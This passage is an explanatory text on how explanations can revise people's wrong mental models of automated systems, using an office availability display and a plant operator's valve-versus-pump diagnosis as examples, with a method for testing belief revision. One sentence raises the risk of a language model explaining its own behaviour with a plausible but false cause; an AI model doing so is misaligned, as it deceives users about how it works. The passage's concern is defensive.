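It does require the person to think of an alternative. An operator whose mental model doesn't include the pump can list reasons to doubt that the valve is stuck, but cannot argue that the pump has failed. Someone who has not heard the first diagnosis may be able to suggest the alternative, as outsiders did for the nuclear crews. But a colleague with the same training may have the same gap, so a maintenance engineer might be more useful than another operator.

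### A new explanation for the office door

The office worker who thought managers set the colour by hand could blame an odd display on a forgetful manager. A better demonstration would use a case in which no manager could have changed the colour.

Suppose the researchers find that voices in a manager's office usually turn her display red. They ask the manager to leave her computer on her desk and stand in the corridor with the worker, where the worker can see her hands. The display is green. The researchers then ask the worker to predict what will happen to the display when someone plays a recording of a conversation in the empty office. If the manager sets the colour, the display should stay green.

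Suppose the worker is 95% sure that managers set the colour, which is odds of 19 to 1. The display has an 80% chance of turning red if a program controls it, but only a 2% chance if the manager does, perhaps because a colleague can set it for her. If it turns red, the odds fall to 19 × 0.02 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.5 to 1, so the worker should now be only about 32% sure. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much one well-chosen case can change a belief.

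The worker may still suspect a trick. A card beside the display could supply the missing cause:

> A program on the manager's computer sets this colour, although it is easy to think that managers set it by hand, like the old door tags. For three months, the program asked her once an hour whether people could interrupt her, and recorded the typing, sound and other activity at the time. It now compares current activity with those records to estimate how she would answer. The program cannot detect whether she is in the room or whether her door is shut, so voices in her office can turn the display red even when she is out.

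The card names the mistake and explains why it is understandable. It then shows how the inputs lead to a colour, and ends with a limit that staff need to know about.

The phrases on the display also need to change. "The program chose red because it detected talking" would be harder to mistake for the manager's own words than "talking detected".

### Measuring whether a mental model has changed

The worker might read the card, agree with it and go on thinking as before. A worker might also replace the old belief with another wrong one, such as a fixed rule that talking always means red. A test therefore needs cases that separate all the models a person is likely to hold:

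| Case | Managers set the colour | Fixed rule: talking means red | Program compares with past records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager is talking on the phone and does not want visitors | Red | Red | Probably red |
| The manager is in the corridor while a recording of voices plays in her office | No change | Turns red | Probably turns red |
| Two offices are equally noisy, but one manager is used to noise and has usually reported being free | Depends on the managers | Both red | May differ |

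The phone call doesn't show which model the worker holds. The recording shows whether it is a model of a manager or of a program, and the noisy offices show which of the two kinds of program it is.

With cases like these, researchers can measure revision in five steps:

1. **Find out what the person believes.** Ask how the system produces its output, without suggesting an answer.
2. **Choose the test cases.** Most should be cases where the old and correct models disagree. A few should be cases where they agree, to show whether the explanation has confused people about things they already understood.
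3. **Ask for a prediction and a reason.** People can guess a colour. For this reason, Kulesza and colleagues ignored which folder their participants chose and marked only the reasons. If researchers do count predictions, they need enough of them. With eight cases and two possible answers to each, a person who guesses will get at least seven right only about 3.5% of the time.
4. **Compare with another group.** Give some people an ordinary explanation of similar length, and take both explanations away before the test.
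5. **Test again after a few weeks, with new cases.** Otherwise, people may simply remember their earlier answers.

Asking people about their beliefs can help them revise those beliefs by bringing the misconception to mind. Danielson and colleagues describe an experiment that checked for this effect by giving only some participants a test beforehand. Those who took the test had an advantage, but the refutation text still worked better than an ordinary one. Researchers could likewise skip the opening questions for half of their participants.

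Asking users whether they understand the system is no substitute for this procedure. In the exercise experiment, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, list mental models separately from satisfaction and trust as something to measure.

### When a better explanation does harm

Methods that change people's minds can also make them believe something false. A writer can state a correct belief, deny it, and supply a plausible but false cause, and the result will look just like a good refutation text. This is especially dangerous when a language model explains its own behaviour. Its explanation should therefore point to something users can check for themselves, as the recording in the empty office does.

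An explanation can also worsen a mental model that was right or nearly right. A card simplified to "talking turns the display red" would correct the worker who believed in the remote control but might mislead the three whose models were already close to the truth. Designers should count how many people an explanation misleads as well as how many it helps.

Danielson and colleagues report that backfire effects from correcting a misconception seem to be rare and small. Some researchers have worried that repeating the misconception might spread it to people who had never heard of it, or that too many counterarguments might put readers off. But most of the evidence on these effects comes from people with time to read. In an emergency, even a short, accurate explanation can take an operator's attention away from the plant.

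### Training and live faults

Most of these methods belong in training. Refutation texts, tutorials and simulator experiments take time, and people must be able to make wrong predictions without damaging anything. During a live fault, the operator needs the right diagnosis first and can revise the mental model later.

A short contrastive explanation could still help in the control room. When the flow drops, the screen might show "Pressure before the valve is low. A stuck valve would make it high. Check the pump." This message compares the operator's likely diagnosis with the rival one and gives a reading that distinguishes them. If the message is wrong, the operator can find out by checking the pressure gauge. The message also suggests the pump to an operator who has never thought about it. Nobody has shown that such messages work under stress, and the exercise experiment suggests that people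 would often follow a wrong one, so designers should test them with faulty advice as well as good advice.

During a live fault, a colleague who has not heard the first diagnosis can also give an independent opinion, if the crew can spare a minute. Meanwhile, the operator can ask what the gauges should show if the valve is not stuck.

After the fault, if an operator still believes that pumps either run or stop, a trainer could set the simulator's pump to half power, ask the operator to predict the flow and pressure, and then start the pump.
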